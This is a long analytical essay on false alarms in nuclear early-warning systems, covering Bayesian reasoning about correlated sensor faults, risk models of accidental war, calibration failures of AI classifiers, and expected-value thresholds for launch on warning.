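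Adding more sensors does not help if the same fault can set them all off, and it can even make a unanimous alarm weaker evidence of an attack. *Too good to be true* (Gunn, Chapeau-Blondeau and colleagues, 2016) shows this effect in a general analysis of unanimous evidence. Suppose a hundred sensors have the same 99% detection rate and the same shared fault. There is a good chance that at least one would miss a real attack, whereas the fault sets off all of them. If all hundred raise the alarm, the probability of an attack is about 7%, lower than it was with two. Using examples from archaeology, law and cryptography, Gunn and colleagues found that even a low rate of systemic failure makes high confidence very hard to reach. For some cryptographic tests, ignoring such failures had led people to underestimate an error rate by a factor of up to 2^80.

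The same problem appears if people are unsure whether the sensors are independent. Suppose an engineer is 90% confident that two sensors share no faults, but thinks there is a 10% chance that half of their false alarms are shared. The expected share is again 5%, so two alarms should still leave the engineer with a 16% belief in an attack. *Bayesian Updating of the Probability of Nuclear Attack*, an analysis of the US warning system, treats this kind of uncertainty as a separate problem. Evidence about the error rates may be so scarce that the estimates are imprecise, and the paper examines how much this should matter when the danger is an accidental nuclear attack.

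Two sensors can also correctly detect the same launch when there is no attack. In 1995, a satellite and a radar could both have detected the Norwegian research rocket. Their agreement would have been excellent evidence of a launch but much weaker evidence of an attack, because the same harmless rocket would have caused both detections.

An AI system whose designers treated the two sensors as independent would therefore report a 99.9% probability of attack when the evidence supported 16%, even if its arithmetic were correct.

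### What a crisis changes

In a crisis, the chance of an attack is higher even before any alarm goes off. Suppose this prior chance rises from 1 in 10 million to 1 in 10,000 per window (about 1.4% a day), while the sensors stay as reliable as before.

| Evidence | Chance of attack in peacetime | Chance of attack in a crisis |
| --- | --- | --- |
| One alarm, second sensor not yet able to report | 1% | 91% |
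| One alarm, second sensor silent when it should have detected the attack | 0.01% | 9% |
| Two alarms, with 5% of false alarms shared | 16% | 99.5% |
| Two alarms, treated as independent | 99.9% | 99.9999% |

A single alarm that operators should almost certainly dismiss in peacetime can justify a 91% belief that an attack is under way when advisers already think the danger is higher. This reasoning is correct if the numbers are right. But the prior, the probability of attack that advisers assume before the alarm, is a political judgment about what the other side is likely to do, and nobody can check it against a long record of nuclear attacks. If advisers overestimated that probability tenfold, the same alarm would justify a belief of only 50%.

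The sensors are also unlikely to be exactly as reliable in a crisis as at other times. Both sides move missiles, run exercises and probe each other's networks, so there are more events to misread. Procedures may loosen too. Hayes writes that in the US system for warning troops abroad, an operator must take two separate actions to release a missile report, to prevent accidents. In a crisis or war, the site commander may reduce this to one. If false alarms became ten times as common, the 91% would again fall to about 50%.

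The US at one time let political judgment take the place of a sensor report. Bruce Blair, a specialist on nuclear command, wrote that NORAD in effect gave equal weight to satellites, radars and strategic intelligence (its estimate of the enemy's intentions). If any two of the three indicated an attack, that was enough for a high-confidence assessment. *Analyzing and Reducing the Risks of Inadvertent Nuclear War* (Barrett, Baum and Hostetler, 2013) quotes Blair's warning that high tension and one false alarm could have been enough to convince NORAD that an attack had begun. It is unclear whether any such rule is still in use.

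The rule has some justification, because in the worked example the crisis multiplies the prior odds by about 1,000, far more than a second sensor with shared faults could. But intelligence about a crisis is evidence that an attack might come, and it cannot show that missiles are in the air. It may also influence how people read the sensors. An officer who expects an attack is more likely to see one in an ambiguous signal, and NORAD would then be counting the crisis intelligence twice. *Probabilistic Warnings in National Security Crises* (Blum and Paté-Cornell, 2016) models an analyst with a similar problem, who must decide whether to alert a leader based on signals that may be independent or correlated.

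### What merging the data can hide

Correcting for shared faults requires knowing which sensors reported what. Richter and Tom fear that officers would lose this information under the Chinese designs for data fusion, which merges sensor data. One of those designs comes from researchers at a Chinese military missile test complex who wanted to detect ballistic missiles faster and more automatically.

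Fusing sensor data can average out errors in individual sensors, keep the warning system working when one sensor fails, and save time. Bayes' rule is itself a method of fusion. The danger comes from merging the data before each kind of sensor has produced its own result. An officer who receives a single figure of 99.9% can't tell whether it came from two independent detections or from one fault that affected both sensors, and can't recalculate it with a better estimate of the probability of shared faults.

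A fused score can also let one very strong signal make up for a missing one. Suppose the satellites appear to show 200 missiles, and the designers assumed that a false alarm of that size would occur in only 1 window in 10 billion. The radars should have detected the missiles by now but have found nothing, which cuts the odds of an attack a hundredfold. The fused probability of an attack is still 91%, even in peacetime. Under dual phenomenology, the lack of a radar detection would have prevented confirmation. The designers' assumption is weak because a computer fault can display 200 missiles as easily as two.

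Even the simpler task of avoiding double counting takes deliberate work. According to Hayes, the US system sends sensor reports over both a fast path and a slower one built to survive an attack, then deletes the duplicates. The US instruction also has a procedure for when operators release a single missile event under two track numbers. Marsh warned that if a satellite and a radar placed the same launch in slightly different locations, the display might show two launches.

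Richter and Tom acknowledge that China could fuse its data and still require two kinds of sensor to agree. Signs of this would include "dual algorithms", their term for separate AI assessments for each kind of sensor, and evidence that officers used the fused result only as advice. Richter and Tom found few such signs in Chinese journals.

A careful designer could build a model that combines the sensors' reports, accounts for faults that affect several sensors at once, and shows how much each sensor contributed to the result. But the designer would need to know how often such faults occur, and very few are known. It is also unclear whether anyone could trust the probabilities that a machine-learning model produced from so little data.

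### Missed attacks and false reports

A warning system can miss a real attack or report one that isn't happening. If a sensor's operators change only how strong a signal must be before they report it, reducing one kind of error increases the other. Marsh wrote that this tradeoff always holds, but better equipment or software, such as the Space Force's filter, can reduce one error without increasing the other.

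The same choice arises in deciding how many sensors must agree. The table below compares the options using the invented numbers from the worked example, including the shared faults, on the assumption that the sensors miss attacks independently.

| Rule for reporting an attack | Attacks missed | False reports |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Either sensor is enough | 1 in 10,000 | About 1 a year |
| Only one sensor exists | 1 in 100 | About 1 every 2 years |
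| Both sensors must agree | 1 in 50 | About 1 every 38 years |

None of these rules brings false reports down to zero, and Strategic Command's instruction concedes that no setting can.

The instruction puts speed first for troops abroad because a false report there mostly sends people to shelter for nothing. It requires "unambiguous" warning of an attack on North America because a false report of one could contribute to a nuclear launch. Hayes objects that real information is usually degraded, and that a system designed around unambiguous information is likely to be "misleading if not delusional".

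The two warning systems also share infrared satellites and a control station, so Hayes expects that a fault or a cyberattack could affect both at once. He worries that an error in a regional conflict could now spread quickly to the centralised system that warns of nuclear attack.

China may weigh missed attacks and false alarms differently from the United States. Richter and Tom cite a 2018 analysis of 904 Chinese-language technical writings on AI, which found that the writers worried mainly about missed detections, unlike American military analysts. That would make sense for a country with a small nuclear force that an enemy might hope to destroy. But a system tuned to miss very little will produce more false alarms, and if China has no firm rule requiring two kinds of sensor to agree, it has less protection against them.

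### Estimates of how often a false alarm would start a war

Several researchers have tried to turn this reasoning into a probability of nuclear war. They borrow from probabilistic risk assessment, which engineers use in fields such as nuclear power and spaceflight to study disasters that have not yet happened. Engineers identify the events that would have to lead up to a disaster and estimate the probability of each. In *Probabilistic Risk Assessment*, Hellman thinks the method is promising for nuclear war but warns of significant difficulties in applying it.

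Marsh produced one of the most reassuring estimates. NORAD's records showed six threat assessment conferences between 1977 and 1983, which Marsh rounded to one false alarm a year. If the president would launch on a warning from one kind of sensor, an accidental war might come after as little as a year. If the president waited for warnings from two kinds, the false alarms would have to overlap for at least three minutes, long enough to carry out a launch order. For land-based missiles, the second would have to begin within 27 minutes of the first. Marsh calculated that this would happen about once in 19,467 years and concluded that the United States would probably never launch by accident under this policy.

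The calculation assumes that false alarms are independent. If 5% of them came from shared faults, a double alarm would occur about once in 20 years. Marsh also left out sabotage and human error. In the thesis's favour, the 5% figure is hypothetical, and Marsh says that the sensor sites had detected nothing in any of the six cases. But that can't be true of all six, because Hart and Goldwater traced one of the conferences to a real Soviet missile launch.

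In *Accidental Nuclear War*, Wallace, Crissey and Sennott (1986) reached a much more alarming result by looking only at crises. They assumed that the superpowers would be ready to launch on warning in a serious crisis, because submarines and missiles based in Europe left so little time to check an alarm. Using NORAD's data, they estimated a roughly 50% chance that a lengthy crisis would produce a false alarm severe enough to trigger an attack. In *Untrustworthy PALS* (Banner 1986), a *Peace Magazine* interview, Wallace pointed out that the Cuban missile crisis had altered both sides' alert status for 30 days. He said that under certain conditions in a crisis, a single unconfirmed warning could cause a war.

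Models of this type compare how long a false alarm lasts with how long leaders have to decide. If the time needed to resolve an alarm follows an exponential distribution with a mean of *y* minutes, and leaders have *w* minutes, the chance that the alarm is still unresolved at the deadline is *e* to the power of −*w*/*y*.

The result is extremely sensitive to *w*. NORAD held 255 conferences about possible threats in 1983. At that rate, there would be about 21 in a 30-day crisis. Suppose each takes an average of 3.5 minutes to resolve. If leaders have a little over 20 minutes, as they might against land-based missiles, there is about a 6% chance that at least one alarm will take longer than that to resolve. If they have just over three minutes, as they might against submarine missiles, it is almost certain that at least one will. These times come from the middle of the ranges for the United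 States in Barrett and colleagues' *Appendix and Supplement* (2013), which are based on the work of Wallace and colleagues.

Those conferences probably weren't all serious alarms, either. Marsh criticized an earlier study by Sennott and Crissey for counting every conference about a possible threat as a false alarm. The number had risen from 43 in 1977, but Marsh attributed the rise to more sensitive sensors, more Soviet missile tests and new criteria for calling a conference. Marsh also objected that the study assumed automatic retaliation whenever an alarm lasted too long. The later estimate of 50% is therefore better read as the chance of a dangerous alarm than as the chance of a war, and it doesn't measure how often crises occur.

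Barrett and colleagues added that missing step. They built a fault tree, a diagram of the combinations of events that could lead to a mistaken launch by the United States or Russia, and ran it 10,000 times with inputs drawn from wide ranges. Their main inputs were:

- **Crises.** They put the chance of a US-Russian crisis between zero and 6% a year, with 2% the most likely value, and assumed that a crisis would last 13 to 30 days.
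- **False alarms.** They took the rates from NORAD's records for 1977 to 1983 and applied them to both countries.
- **The evidence needed.** In calm times, only an alarm serious enough for a threat assessment conference could lead to a launch. In a crisis, a lesser alarm could do so if it remained unresolved.
- **The leader's decision.** If a false alarm reached a leader as a high-confidence warning in a crisis, they treated every probability of launch from 0 to 100% as equally likely.

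They also included nuclear terrorism that one country might mistake for an attack by the other, but it contributed far less than ordinary false alarms.

In the preprint of their article, Barrett and colleagues estimated the chance of a mistaken launch at 2% per year on average, with a median of 0.9% and a 90% range of 0.02% to 7%. Assuming leaders would never believe an alarm in calm times, the average fell to 1% and the median to 0.3%. They advise readers to pay more attention to the ranges and overall trends than to any single figure.

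About half of the average risk came from crises, although the inputs imply that the two countries would be in one less than 0.2% of the time, or about 14 hours a year on average. This is mostly because much weaker evidence counts in the model during a crisis. The serious alarms that count even in calm times occurred at most twice a year, while the lesser alarms that can count only in a crisis occurred dozens or hundreds of times.

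There is little data to test the model against. Barrett and colleagues noted that no mistaken launch had occurred between 1975 and 2012, which is statistically hard to reconcile with an annual risk above 8%. Their estimate is consistent with that record, but an estimate a thousand times smaller would be too. NORAD has not released its false alarm rates since the mid-1980s, so the model's inputs are more than forty years old. The model also treats Russian procedures as equivalent to American ones. If Podvig is right that Russia normally waits for nuclear explosions on its territory, much of the Russian share of the risk disappears.

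The estimate of how leaders would behave in calm times is even weaker. Barrett and colleagues found one relevant case, the Norwegian rocket of 1995, in which Russia did not launch. They assumed at first that every probability of a launch was equally likely, then updated on that case, which implies an average one-in-three chance that a leader would launch. Podvig doubts that the alarm even reached Yeltsin that day. Removing the case for that reason would raise the average to one in two, so the estimated danger would rise because the incident was less serious than people thought.

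The model also assumes that false alarms arrive at random and are no more common in a crisis than at other times. This probably understates the risk, because a crisis can produce misleading signals and make leaders readier to believe them. Podvig (2025) writes that false alarms could be significantly more dangerous in a crisis or a tense period such as the autumn of 1983. *A Model For The Probability Of Nuclear War*, a later work by Baum, de Neufville and Barrett, sets out 14 interrelated ways a nuclear war could begin and distinguishes between false alarms in peacetime, in a crisis and during a conventional war.

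## Why an AI can be confident and wrong about its own sensors

The calculations so far took the sensors' error rates as known. An AI system that classifies warning data has to learn the equivalent of those rates from examples, and its reported confidence is only as reliable as those examples. Older systems could be overconfident too. *A Stable Nuclear Future?* (Horowitz, Scharre and Velez-Green, 2019) recounts Petrov's statement that the Soviet system gave its 1983 warning the "highest" confidence. Petrov himself put the chance of a real attack at 50%.

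### What calibration measures

A model is calibrated if its stated confidence matches how often it is right. Guo, Pleiss and colleagues (2017), in *On Calibration of Modern Neural Networks*, define perfect calibration like this:

*P(the answer is right, given a stated confidence of p) = p, for every p from 0 to 1*

So if a model gives 100 answers with 80% confidence, about 80 of them should be right. Nobody can check this for every value of *p* with a limited number of cases. Researchers instead sort the answers into bins by confidence and compare each bin's average confidence with its share of right answers. The expected calibration error (ECE) is the average gap, weighted by the size of the bins:

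*ECE = sum over all bins of (answers in the bin ÷ all answers) × |share right − average confidence|*

The maximum calibration error is the largest gap between confidence and accuracy in any one bin. Guo and colleagues suggest it for high-risk uses, where the worst case matters more than the average.

Suppose a classifier assesses 10,000 detections, none of which is an attack. This table sorts them by the probability of attack that it reports.

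| Reported probability of attack | Detections | Real attacks | Gap | Contribution to ECE |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| 1% | 9,990 | 0 | 1 point | 1.0 points |
| 99% | 10 | 0 | 99 points | 0.1 points |

The expected calibration error is about 1.1%, which would normally count as very good, but the classifier has reported ten times that a nuclear attack was nearly certain. Those ten reports account for only 9% of the calibration error.

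The maximum error shows the problem in this table, but it wouldn't under Guo and colleagues' definition, which sorts answers by the model's confidence in the answer it chose. A 1% chance of attack counts as 99% confidence in "no attack", so all 10,000 answers fall into the same bin. The answers in that bin were given with 99% confidence and were right 99.9% of the time, so both measures come to 0.9% and the classifier looks slightly underconfident.

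A well-calibrated model can also be useless. *Can You Trust Your Model's Uncertainty?* (Ovadia, Nado and colleagues, 2019) points out that a model can get a perfect calibration score by giving the overall frequency every time. A warning system that did this would always report the same tiny chance of attack, so it would never give a warning. Many researchers therefore prefer the Brier score, which is the average squared difference between the stated probability and the outcome (1 if the event happened, 0 if it didn't). It also rewards a model for telling these cases apart. But it is still an average, and in the example it comes to 0.001, close to the perfect score of 0.

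### Where false confidence comes from

One cause is the lack of real nuclear attacks to learn from. Data from conventional wars are a poor substitute because, as AI Frontiers' *AI Will Not Start a Nuclear War, but Humans Might* (2026) points out, no two wars are the same.

Astronomers who search for signals from other civilisations have a similar problem. *Missed Detections and False Alarms in a CNN Technosignature Detector* (2026) tests a neural network built for this search by inserting 15,000 artificial signals into its data. The network missed signals with unfamiliar shapes, and it performed worse on brighter signals, even those of the kind it was trained on. It also flagged one family of interference about as readily as real signals, because it used only the recordings made while the telescope pointed at the target. Those recordings showed what a signal looked like but not where it came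 from. A warning model that received only finished missile tracks, without the sensor data behind them, would have much the same weakness.

Simulations can supply artificial attacks, but they include only the faults their designers thought of. A simulator built before June 1980 might have included a dead radar or a noisy line, but probably not a chip that turned zeros into 2s in otherwise correct messages.

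Even a large set of real data goes out of date. *Distribution shift* is a difference between the data a model learned from and the data it receives in use, such as new weather, a new sensor or a new type of rocket. A model doesn't automatically become less confident when this happens. Many classifiers compute a score for each possible answer and convert the scores into probabilities that add up to 100%. With two answers, the formula is:

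*probability of attack = 1 ÷ (1 + e^−s)*

Here *s* is the score for "attack" minus the score for "no attack", and a difference of 10 gives 99.995%. The formula doesn't account for whether the input resembles the training data. A corrupted input with extreme values can produce an extreme score, much as a straight line fitted to a few points gives absurd answers when extended too far. For images, *Target-Agnostic Calibration under Distribution Shift with Frequency-Aware Gradient Rectification* (2025) proposes a more specific cause: a change of weather, lighting or sensor mostly alters fine detail, which networks often use as a shortcut to a confident answer.

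A model can also be overconfident because the true explanation is not among those it compares. Suppose a model compares only two explanations, an attack and ordinary sensor noise, and 200 orderly missile tracks appear. An attack has a prior probability of 1 in 10 million and would produce tracks like these 1 time in 100. Noise would produce them 1 time in 10^20, so the model gives an attack a probability of almost 100%. If the model also includes a software fault that has a prior probability of 1 in a million and would produce such tracks 1 time in 100, the fault is ten times as likely as an attack to be the cause, and the probability of an attack drops to about 9%.

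Designers could add a catch-all hypothesis for faults that nobody has thought of. But they would have to guess how often such faults occur and how often they resemble an attack, and the model's output would depend almost entirely on those guesses.

Training can also raise confidence. Guo and colleagues noticed that once a network classifies nearly all its training examples correctly, it can still improve its training score by becoming more confident. Larger networks were worse calibrated, although they don't claim to prove the cause. Language models might advise the people reading the warnings, and *Which Answer Did the Seventeen-Year-Old Write?* (2026) cites research by Xie and colleagues suggesting that training these models to maximise a reward tends to make them overconfident, while training them to imitate examples tends to produce calibrated confidence.

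### What tests of real models have found

In 2017, Guo and colleagues measured an expected calibration error of 16.53% in a 110-layer network that sorted photographs into 100 categories. They cut it to 1.26% with temperature scaling, which divides all the scores by one number chosen on held-out examples. This never changes which answer has the highest score. In the two-answer formula above, dividing the scores by 2 would lower a confidence of 99.995% to 99.3%.

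This result rested on the assumption that the test photographs came from the same source as the held-out ones. In 2019, Ovadia and colleagues dropped that assumption by corrupting their test images in 16 ways, such as blurring, each at five strengths. The table shows the calibration errors of networks that sort photographs into ten categories.

| Method | Median error across corruptions | Error exceeded in the worst quarter |
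| --- | --- | --- |
| No correction | 12.7% | 28.8% |
| Temperature scaling | 4.9% | 18.0% |
| Ensemble of ten networks | 3.7% | 11.0% |

Ensembles, which combine the answers of separately trained models, did best, but every method got worse as the corruption increased. Most of the networks trained on handwritten digits were "confidently wrong" about images that weren't digits. In a test on bacterial DNA that included unfamiliar bacteria, even the best method was right less than 65% of the time when it was at least 90% confident.

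Later research has found the same problem and some partial remedies. In *Expectation Consistency Loss* (2026), a digit classifier's calibration error was about 1.5% on familiar sources of images and 16.2% on a new one. *Where are we with calibration under dataset shift in image classification?* (Roschewitz, Mehta and colleagues, 2025) covers 420 models trained on eight tasks with realistic changes in the data, such as a different hospital scanner or country. Ensembles improved calibration, as did starting from a large model already trained on broad data. But methods that improved calibration on changed data often made it worse on familiar data, so an engineer may have to choose between better calibration in everyday conditions and in unusual ones.

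The closest public evidence to missile warning comes from a coastal radar at Yantai in China. *Label-Free Performance Estimation of Deep Learning Based Radar Detectors in Time-Varying Environments* (Zang, Lin and colleagues, 2026) evaluates eight detectors on 71 recordings of ships, buoys and simulated targets, made hourly over less than three days as the sea grew rougher or calmer. Each detector was trained on one recording and tested on the other 70. If the detectors had been calibrated, their average confidence would have matched their accuracy. Instead, the error rate it implied was off by about 32 percentage points on average, even in the simple task of telling a target from the sea. The implied rate was usually too low, and the gap was largest when the detectors performed worst.

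This was a severe test, because a military developer would presumably train on far more than about a minute of data. A missile warning radar also scans the sky, not the sea. But the detectors' confidence didn't reflect the change in the sea, even though nothing had broken or attacked the Yantai radar.

Results for frontier language models are mixed. *ConfidenceBench* (ffrench-Constant, Huang and colleagues, 2026) asked 15 models 200 multiple-choice questions, some of them practically unanswerable, such as the colour of a particular kiosk in Madrid on a particular day. The two best models, Claude Opus 4.6 and Gemini 3.1 Pro Preview, had Brier scores of 0.103 (lower is better). Guessing at random and reporting 25% confidence would score 0.1875, and five of the models did worse. The strongest models were, if anything, underconfident on the unanswerable questions, which is the safer mistake for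 a warning system.

Models do much worse when they predict their own success at something new. In *Does a Frontier Large Language Model Know What It Can Solve?* (Khaitan, Ortega and colleagues, 2026), GPT-5.6 Sol Ultra chose open mathematical problems that it rated itself at least 50% likely to solve. On the 87 that remained after an audit, it forecast a 61.7% chance of success on average but solved 10.3%. Letting the model pick the problems probably exaggerated the gap, because it would tend to pick the ones it had overestimated. Its forecasts were still useful for ranking, because a problem it solved had a higher forecast than one it didn't about 71% of the time.

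Even ranking a model's answers by its stated confidence can fail. *Which Answer Did the Seventeen-Year-Old Write?* tested six frontier models on guessing an author's age. For five of them, stated confidence was either unrelated to whether an answer was right or tended to be higher when the answer was wrong.

Models that state the same confidence can also differ in accuracy. In *Clean Scores, Buried Evidence, and Confident Wrong*, Sánchez (2026) gave several models a chart-reading quiz. GPT-5.6 Sol and Gemini 3.1 Pro both stated about 98% confidence on average, but GPT-5.6 Sol was right 97% of the time and Gemini 84%. In a separate test with financial documents, Sánchez hid the relevant files among irrelevant ones, and all six models became less accurate. Gemini fell from 85% to 67.5%. A warning centre in a crisis would also have to find a few important facts among many irrelevant ones. Some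 of the paper's conclusions depend on how strictly the answers are graded.

### How much testing would be enough

Suppose a system runs for *n* independent trials without a failure. The highest failure rate consistent with this at 95% confidence is the *p* that solves (1 − *p*)^*n* = 0.05, or about 3/*n*. A thousand trials without a failure therefore show only that the rate is probably below 3 in 1,000.

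In the worked example of two sensors, shared faults caused a false double alarm in 5 in every 10 million ten-minute windows. To show that the rate is no higher than this, engineers would have to observe about 6 million windows, or 114 years, without such a fault. A system whose true rate was exactly 5 in 10 million would nearly always fail this test, since about three faults would occur in that time. A test that allowed one fault would take about 180 years.

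Given that rate, two alarms in peacetime justify only a 16% belief in an attack. It would take more than 60,000 years to show that shared faults were rare enough to justify a 99% belief.

Ten years without a shared fault would only put the rate of such faults below about 6 in a million. If the true rate were near that limit, two alarms would mean less than a 2% chance of attack. Updates weaken this evidence further, because a record of safe operation applies only to the version that produced it. A bad update caused the false attack in the opening scenario.

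The same rule applies to missed attacks. The Space Force's filter removed none of the real launches in its trial on more than 100,000 past tracks. If those tracks had the usual mix of about 1,200 false ones for each real one, only about 83 were real launches. The result is therefore consistent with a filter that discards as many as 1 real launch in 28. The evidence is stronger if the trial included extra real launches.

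Engineers can avoid some of the waiting by inserting faults, as the astronomers did with signals. This shows how the software responds to each kind of fault inserted, and 15,000 insertions can reveal many weaknesses. But it can't show how often faults occur in service, and engineers can only insert faults that someone has imagined. Running a hundred copies of the system for a year doesn't produce a hundred years of evidence either, because a mistake in the code would affect every copy.

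*Develop a Risk Assessment Framework for AI Integration*, a policy memo published by the Federation of American Scientists, recommends testing AI for nuclear command under a wide range of realistic conditions, with data relevant to its actual use. Such tests would find more problems than general benchmarks do. But Shanahan, a retired US general, writes in *Artificial Intelligence and Nuclear Command and Control* (2025) that no current simulation can capture the complexity of the whole nuclear command system in a real crisis, and that exercises and wargames are crucial but insufficient.

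### Remedies, and where each one fails

Checking sensors against each other, as officers did in 1979 and 1980, can catch a false warning unless the sensors share a fault. AI can add a new shared fault, because satellite and radar classifiers trained on attacks from the same simulator can learn the same mistake. Zang and colleagues warn that detectors trained on the same data may make the same errors, which nobody can find by looking for disagreement between the detectors.

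Combining sensors can improve calibration without making errors easier to spot. *Uncertainty-Aware Multimodal Anti-UAV Detection via Evidential Fusion and Conflict-Discounted Belief Aggregation* (2026) describes a drone detector that merges infrared and colour cameras. Its calibration error was 5.7%, compared with 8.2% for infrared alone. But its reported uncertainty was slightly worse than that of either camera alone at separating wrong answers from right ones.

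A cross-check also needs data from all its sensors. *Conformal Fusion Under Missing Modalities* (Moayedikia, 2026) warns about models that stay just as confident after losing a source of data, because an operator can't tell whether an answer is based on full or partial data. The paper suggests having the model account for which sensors are working and attribute its uncertainty to the missing ones. This would help if a radar stopped sending data, but not if it sent false data while appearing to work.

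Another remedy is a program that recognises unfamiliar inputs and marks the classifier's answer as unreliable. It might have caught the random numbers on the 1980 displays. But a real nuclear attack would be unfamiliar too, so the program could flag one for differing from the simulations, and accept a leaked test like the one in 1979 because it matched the simulations exactly. *Adaptive Confidence Regularization for Multimodal Failure Detection* (2026) says that calibration and the detection of unfamiliar inputs often fail to identify the individual answers that people should reject.

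Zang and colleagues propose a cleverer version, which compares the detector's outputs over a period with the mix of targets and background in its training data and treats a large difference as a sign of error. For the Yantai radar, this reduced the misjudgment from 32 percentage points to between 2 and 4. But the many missiles in a mass attack would also change the mix, so a detector that was working perfectly would appear to be failing. The method also estimates an error rate for a whole batch of data, so it wouldn't show whether a particular alarm was real, which is what a president would need to know.

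Ensembles have the best record in the experiments. Their members disagree most on inputs that the training data cover least, and Ovadia and colleagues found that five models gave most of the benefit. But all the members receive the same corrupted feed, and if none of them includes the fault as a possible explanation, they can agree on the wrong answer. *Modality Fault Lines* (2026) measures how much different models' failures overlap on the same questions. The overlap was 0.17 with clean inputs and rose as high as 0.49 when the researchers corrupted the inputs. Some failures remained specific to one model, so an ensemble would still have caught some errors, but a smaller share of them when the inputs were corrupted.

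Conformal prediction comes closer to a guarantee. Engineers measure how badly the model's output fits the true answer in a set of past cases, then set a threshold that, say, 99% of those cases meet. For a new case, the system reports every answer that meets the threshold, which might be "attack", "no attack" or both. Reporting both means the data don't settle the question. The reported answers will include the true one at least 99% of the time, even if the model is poor.

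The guarantee holds only if the new case comes from the same pool as the old ones, so it would not cover a new fault or a first nuclear attack. It is also an average over all cases, and since almost no window contains an attack, a system that always reported "no attack" would easily meet the 99% target. Engineers could require 99% for attacks separately, but they would need at least 99 recorded attacks to get a useful threshold. Simulated attacks would not solve this, because a real attack would not come from the same pool.

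Finally, the system could abstain, giving no assessment when it is too uncertain. A model that overstates its confidence could still abstain sensibly, as long as its confidence is lower when it is more likely to be wrong. But choosing the threshold is difficult. If GPT-5.6 Sol Ultra had attempted only the problems it rated 75% or higher, it would still have failed on 13 of 17. ffrench-Constant and colleagues also cite an earlier benchmark, AbstentionBench, which found that training models to reason can make them worse at declining unanswerable questions.

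Abstaining also takes time that the warning chain may not have, because people would have to interpret the raw data themselves, perhaps after years of relying on the software. A system that abstained in every strange situation would give no assessment when they most wanted its help.

### The case that AI would still reduce false alarms

None of this shows that a warning system with AI would be worse than one without it. Horowitz and colleagues note that automation has made airliners and nuclear power plants safer, and they expect that, if properly used, it could make nuclear operations more reliable and give leaders more time. The Federation of American Scientists' memo also says it could give leaders more time, and notes that early-warning sensors already use simpler forms of AI. Shanahan worries that AI will create false confidence in what leaders are told, but also lists better early warning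 among its possible stabilising effects. Shanahan's overall judgment is that the risks of speeding up nuclear decisions or reducing the human part in them probably outweigh the benefits, but better sensors don't require either change.

People are not perfectly calibrated either. The one volunteer who took the ConfidenceBench test had internet access and a minute per question, and scored 0.105, about the same as the best models. An AI that correctly reported a 16% chance of attack could calm officers who had just seen two alarms and thought the matter was settled.

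The gains would be greatest for ordinary clutter, where there are plenty of examples. Suppose that, in the worked example, software removed 80% of the false alarms that affect only one sensor. Each sensor would then give a false alarm about once in eight years instead of once in two. This would help, particularly in a crisis, when a single alarm might convince people that an attack was under way. But false alarms on both sensors would still occur about once in 38 years, because nearly all of them come from shared faults that the software would not remove. Two alarms in peacetime would still mean a 16% chance of attack, and officers who had seen the software remove so many false alarms might find it harder to believe that the chance was so low.

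## How a belief becomes a decision to launch

A government that is 95% sure it is under attack still has to decide whether to launch at once or wait, and either choice could be a disaster. Decision theorists usually compare such options by expected value. They multiply the value of each possible outcome by its probability, add up the results for each option, and choose the option with the highest total.

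### The launch threshold

Suppose a president or an AI system must choose between launching on warning and waiting to retaliate after the first explosions. Let *p* be the probability that the attack is real. If it is real, launching now gains an amount *B* over retaliating later, mostly because the country fires missiles that it would otherwise lose. If the alarm is false, launching does an amount of harm *C*, because it starts a nuclear war. The expected gain from launching now is:

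*p × B − (1 − p) × C*

This is greater than zero when:

*p > C ÷ (B + C)*

The rule is to launch if the odds of a real attack are higher than *C* to *B*. The table shows how this threshold rises with the harm of a mistaken launch.

| Harm of a mistaken launch (*C*) | Launch if *p* is above |
| --- | --- |
| Equal to *B* | 50% |
| 5 times *B* | 83% |
| 100 times *B* | 99.0% |
| 1,000 times *B* | 99.9% |
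| 1,000,000 times *B* | 99.9999% |

If *C* is 100 times *B*, a 99.9% belief triggers a launch and a 16% belief does not. In the worked example, the same two peacetime alarms produce the higher belief if the system wrongly treats its sensors as independent, and the lower one if it does not. The system's goals and decision rule are the same in both cases, but it calculates an expected gain from launching of about 0.9*B* in the first and an expected loss of about 84*B* in the second.

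A perfectly calibrated system can also reach the launch threshold. In the crisis version of the example, two alarms justify a 99.5% belief in an attack even after allowing for shared faults, so the system would launch. About 1 in 200 such launches would be a response to a false alarm. If advisers had overestimated the prior chance of an attack tenfold, the alarms would justify only a 95% belief, and launching would have an expected loss of about 4*B*.

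### How surviving forces change the answer

*B* is only the advantage of retaliating now over retaliating later, so it depends on what the country would still have after the attack. Suppose a country with only silo missiles builds submarines that an enemy can't find and that could do nine-tenths of what the silo missiles were for. *B* falls to a tenth of its old value. If *C* was 100 times *B* before, it is now 1,000 times *B*, and the threshold rises from 99.0% to 99.9%. In peacetime, even the system that wrongly treats its sensors as independent would then not launch, because it calculates odds of 980 to 1 that the attack is real and the rule requires 1,000 to 1.

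A country that expects to lose nearly everything in a first strike has a much larger *B*. If *C* were only 5 times *B*, the threshold would be 83%. A single alarm in a crisis justifies a 91% belief, which would exceed that threshold.

The fear of losing leaders works in the same way. If an attack might kill everyone with the authority to order a reply, waiting could mean never retaliating at all, so *B* grows to include the value of the whole retaliation. One answer is a "dead hand", which Horowitz and colleagues describe as a system that could launch a counterattack after a surprise strike had killed the leaders. Such a system would reduce the pressure to launch on warning, but it would create other dangers.

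### The value of waiting

The threshold applies to a choice between launching now and not launching at all, but leaders usually have some minutes in which more evidence will arrive. Waiting has no downside until the last moment when an order could still get the missiles out of their silos. A decision-maker who might learn something in that time should therefore wait, even if *p* is already above the threshold.

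After that moment, waiting has a price. Suppose a further check would expose a share *r* of false alarms and would never dismiss a real attack, and that the delay would cost an amount *L* if the attack were real. Waiting is better than launching immediately when:

*(1 − p) × r × C > p × L*

With the 99.5% belief from the crisis, *C* at 100 times *B*, and a check that exposes 90% of false alarms, waiting is worthwhile as long as the delay reduces the benefit of an early launch, *B*, by less than about 46%. So even a decision-maker who is nearly certain of an attack should give up almost half of that benefit to get one more good check. If the check shares a fault with the sensors that raised the alarm, *r* will be close to zero.

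Past alarms suggest that waiting even a few minutes can prevent a mistaken launch. During the 1979 false alarm, a machine that fired as soon as its belief in an attack crossed the threshold could have launched before commanders ruled one out. A computer needs less of the available time to decide than people do, which is a reason for it to act later than they would.

Hypersonic glide weapons may shorten that time. A commentary in AI Frontiers predicts that they will leave leaders less than ten minutes to verify an attack and choose a response. They are not much faster than ordinary long-range missiles, but they can manoeuvre around sensors and get much closer before anyone detects them. After a missile warning, leaders would not have the days to reconsider that US officials had during the Cuban missile crisis. The same commentary points out that those officials proposed many of their most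 dangerous options in the first days of the crisis and later dropped them.

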